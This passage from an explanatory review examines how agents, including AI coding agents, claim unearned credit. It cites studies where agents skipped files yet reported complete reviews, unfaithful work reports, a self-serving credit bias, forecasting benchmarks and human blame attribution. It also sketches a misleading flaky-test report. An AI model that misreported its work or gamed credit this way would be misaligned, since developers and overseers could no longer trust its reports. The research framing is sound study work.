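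### Comparing agents on the same cases

When many agents face the same rule, an auditor can look for those that exploit it most. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to rank them. Its main example is American health insurers. The government pays them more for patients with more diagnoses, and some insurers report diagnoses that patients don't have, which costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year.

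In the model, each insurer has a true diagnosis rate d* and chooses a reported rate d to maximise

R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

where R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures how reluctant the insurer is to game. An auditor who sees only d can't work out λ, because a high rate may come from sick patients or from exaggeration. In one of the paper's examples, the payment equals d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so each insurer adds 1/(2λ) to its true rate.

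| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to game, λ | 10 | 30 |
| True diagnosis rate | 5% | 12% |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Rate it would report for insurer 2's patients | 17% | 13.7% |

Insurer 2 reports more diagnoses, but insurer 1 exaggerates three times as much. The last row ranks them correctly. Chang and colleagues prove that this works in general under their assumptions, so an auditor can rank agents by estimating what each would report for the same patients. They make these estimates by training a statistical model on all the agents' records and then changing the input that identifies the responsible agent.

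They tested the method on simulated data with 20 agents, where they knew the right answer. When the agents had very different populations, auditing the seven agents that the best version ranked as most suspicious caught 86 per cent of the five worst offenders on average. A search for unusual data points caught 52 per cent. When the populations were alike, the same version did no better than that search, but some other versions of the new method still did better.

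The researchers also tried the method on 37,893 people in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. They treated each state as an agent and compared how often its healthcare providers diagnosed diabetes. They had no record of who was gaming, so they checked the ranking against 104 facts about each state's healthcare. States ranked as more prone to gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of exaggerating more. But the strongest of these correlations was only 0.29, with a p-value of 0.036, and the next had a p-value of 0.053. About five of 104 unrelated facts would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so this is very little evidence that the ranking is right.

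The method assumes that all agents face the same payments and costs, that their populations overlap, and that the records contain every relevant difference between patients. It also attributes all remaining differences between agents to gaming, so a doctor who is better at finding real diabetes would appear to be gaming. Chang and colleagues warn that the resulting rankings could lead to false accusations.

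An agent that uses private information to time its actions violates the assumption that the records are complete. If the shop ranked several reminder agents by the credit they earned from similar customers, one that predicted paydays and one that wrote more persuasive reminders could both rank near the top. The shop could still use the ranking to decide which agents to test first with a holdout.

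## Do current AI agents claim unearned credit, and do people notice?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a language agent will use a forecast to time its actions for credit. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving an agent the reminder task and a calendar of the customer's paydays, telling it that the shop credits it with every purchase that follows a reminder, and recording which days it picks. For comparison, they could credit the same agent only for its contribution. Models would probably differ, since some of them followed their own payoffs closely in Malenfant's game and Claude Fable 5 often did not.

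Researchers have instead studied parts of the behaviour separately. The largest body of evidence concerns agents that misreport what they did.

### Claiming work that was not done

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 coding agents to review sets of files, then compared the agents' final reports with logs of the files they had opened. The test, OverclaimBench, has two document tasks (planning a software team's work from its backlog and checking a collection of mathematical proofs) and three code reviews (a security audit, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release). Every model could fit all of a task's files in its context at once, so lack of space cannot explain why an agent skipped any. Each agent attempted each task 20 times, except that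 Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the unopened files. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

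Each task also contained between one and four planted defects for the agent to find.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. These figures pool all five tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Agents that admitted skipping part of the review missed the most defects, but at least their users knew the review was incomplete. Their miss rate was highest partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot.

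In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited helper agents. Agents with helpers more often opened every file. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. They suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look successful, so an agent loses reward by admitting a gap. OpenAI has tried to fix this by training a model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs.

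OverclaimBench measures false reports, so the reminder agent could pass a test like it by describing its reminders accurately. The results still show that many current agents let users overestimate what the agents did, even when nobody has asked them to impress.

False reports are also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found that 37 per cent contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2 per cent of 8,600 sessions. The two figures are compatible because the first study counted any unsupported claim, while the second counted only severe cases.

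### Credit for wins and blame for losses

An agent can also claim too much by taking more credit for good results than blame for bad ones. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 800 language agents playing a foraging game in pairs. In each of 60 rounds, each agent chose one of nine locations. Locations further along offered more food but a greater risk of capture by a predator. The pair foraged at the midpoint of the two choices and split the gain or loss equally. Each agent then rated its share of the credit for a harvest, or of the blame for a capture, from 0 to 1.

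On average, the share of credit the agents claimed after wins was 0.031 higher than the share of blame they claimed after losses. The gap was 0.081 among 764 people who had played the same game. If all claims were accurate, the average gap would be zero, because a pair's true shares add up to 1 after both wins and losses.

Agents and people both took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. In people this tendency was stronger after a capture, so those who had taken the risk accepted extra blame. In agents it was stronger after a harvest.

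All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, which is well behind current models, and most of the differences between them came from personas the researchers wrote. The shares the agents stated did not affect anyone's reward, and the agents could not choose when to act. The experiment found a small self-serving bias in one older model's self-reports, but did not test whether an agent would change its actions to get credit.

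Agents can also seem to protect their own side when something else explains the pattern. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes chains of agents, divided among several companies, that had to work out where a fault began. With three companies, GPT agents were right 13 per cent of the time when the fault began in their own company and 44 per cent when it began elsewhere. Distance along the chain explained the difference, because faults in an agent's own company tend to begin close to that agent. When the researchers compared faults at matching positions, the agents were about equally accurate whether the chain had three companies or one.

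Agents may also lose track of whose idea they are following. In *XYEval* (2026), researchers put misleading advice into users' requests, and the agents' use of phrases such as "I think" more than doubled. The researchers conclude that agents often present the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis. There was little credit to gain here because the suggestions were wrong, but an agent that did the same with a good suggestion would take credit from the user.

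### How well can current models forecast?

The best AI systems now predict public events about as well as the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question against the professionals |
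|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so not every system has the skill yet.

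The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. It found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, the company that employs the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so comparing them with newer AI systems depends on extrapolation. The Institute acknowledges this and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result does not have this weakness because its professionals competed in the same season as the bots.

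To get unearned credit, an agent needs to know more about the baseline than the payer does, but it does not need to match the best forecasters. Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market prices they were shown. Where a public market exists, a payer could use its price as the baseline, leaving the agent little private information to exploit. But there is no market in one customer's paydays, and an agent with access to that customer's records could find them without unusual skill.

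AI systems may still be weaker at forecasting contributions than outcomes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. These estimate how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. The reminder agent would have to make this kind of forecast to choose days when a reminder would be useful, but not to choose busy days.

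### Whom do people hold responsible?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies of how people in Britain and the United States judge who caused an event when a person and an AI system both played a part. Participants read about a user who gave instructions to an AI system, which then hacked into bank accounts, and rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses. In one study, the researchers varied who had chosen the goal of making money and who had chosen hacking as the method.

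| Who made the choices | Rating for the user | Rating for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 82 | 62 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 |

The AI acted last in all three versions, but participants rated the user higher when the user had ordered the hacking, so people do not simply pick the most recent cause. They also seem to consider who intended the harm and who was free to act otherwise. In the second version, the AI was both the last to act and the only one to choose a crime, so we cannot tell from the ratings which of these mattered.

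The tendency to favour the most recent cause is clearer in the fifth study, which split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78 and the language model 69. Their estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the tool (21) and without the language model (24) were not significantly different. So they rated the part that acted last as more of a cause, although they thought both parts had made about the same difference. When the user had ordered the hacking, the gap between the causal ratings was smaller and could have been due to chance. Earlier research cited by Carro and Lagnado found the same preference for the later cause when one person instructs another.

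Participants leaned only partly towards last-touch attribution, which would have given the tool all the responsibility. Their ratings also somewhat resembled multi-touch attribution, in which an extra ad takes a share of the credit from earlier ads whether or not it affected the purchase. Splitting the AI in two cut the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

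These studies concern blame for imaginary crimes, and credit may work differently. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites research in which people tended to divide responsibility for good outcomes between humans and AI but to blame one party for bad outcomes. The preference for the last cause might therefore be weaker when people assign credit.

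### Correcting the wrong decision

In their own experiment, Parakh and Feigh studied what people change after a failure. Each of 26 players commanded a fleet in six short naval battles, with one AI adviser for defence and another for attack. About once a minute, the player decided how many of five aircraft to send to each task. The final score depended on the whole sequence of decisions, so players could not easily tell which ones had mattered.

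The timing of the defence affected scores more than the timing of the attack, and players did best when they sent defending aircraft late and a few at a time. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and left their defence as it was. After a good game, they were more likely to keep the same timing. The researchers suggest that players felt they had too few aircraft left for defence and so held some back from the attack.

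The order of the games could have made this mistake harder to correct. Every hard game, unless it was the last of the six, came before an easier one. A player who lost a hard game and then delayed the next attack would probably have scored better even if the delay didn't help. The study did not test for this effect, and its sample was small. It showed that players often corrected a less important decision, but not that they blamed their most recent one.

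Like last-touch attribution, these habits assign credit without a proper baseline. Carro and Lagnado's participants put some weight on the order of events even when their own estimates of the baseline gave them no reason to, and the naval players changed an easily adjusted decision without learning what it had contributed. Learning algorithms that favour recent actions make a similar error. People do consider intentions and freedom of choice, which last-touch attribution ignores, but an agent that acts freely, visibly and just before a good result would get credit under either approach.

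### Do users notice?

Users do catch some false reports. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a developer asked an agent to deal with missing tables in a database. The agent added code and reported that the tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server, saw the same errors, and challenged the agent, which then found that its code had discarded every instruction for creating the tables.

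On average, resolving such a problem took 4.3 more turns from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded response and execution time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 per cent of their messages about these problems, compared with 18 per cent of messages in other sessions. But the researchers chose cases in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the error, so the results cannot show how often users miss such errors.

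A rough comparison suggests that developers miss most unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues took their cases from an earlier study's list of 1,221 reporting problems, identified through developers' objections. According to Smyth and colleagues, that study covered 20,574 sessions, so there were about six objections per 100 sessions. Of the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled, at most one per session, 37% contained an unsupported claim. The studies used different methods and the list may be incomplete, but the gap is large.

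Software can catch many of the claims that users miss. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the records of the agent's work. It scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. The same language model scored about 13 points lower when it was only asked to look for unfaithful claims.

Unearned credit for a predicted outcome is harder to catch, because nothing goes wrong. Suppose a software test fails at random in 20 per cent of runs, and a developer asks an agent to fix it after a failure. The agent makes a useless change and reruns the test, which has an 80 per cent chance of passing. If it passes and the agent reports that its change fixed the test, a careful detector could flag that the records do not establish this. If the agent reports only that it made a change and the test now passes, both statements are true,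 and the developer will probably infer that the change fixed the test. Voters in Schleiter and Tavits's experiments took away only part of the government's credit even after reading why it had called an early election, and the developer has no such hint. Running the old code a few more times would show how often the test passes without the change, but the developer has little reason to do this once the test has passed.
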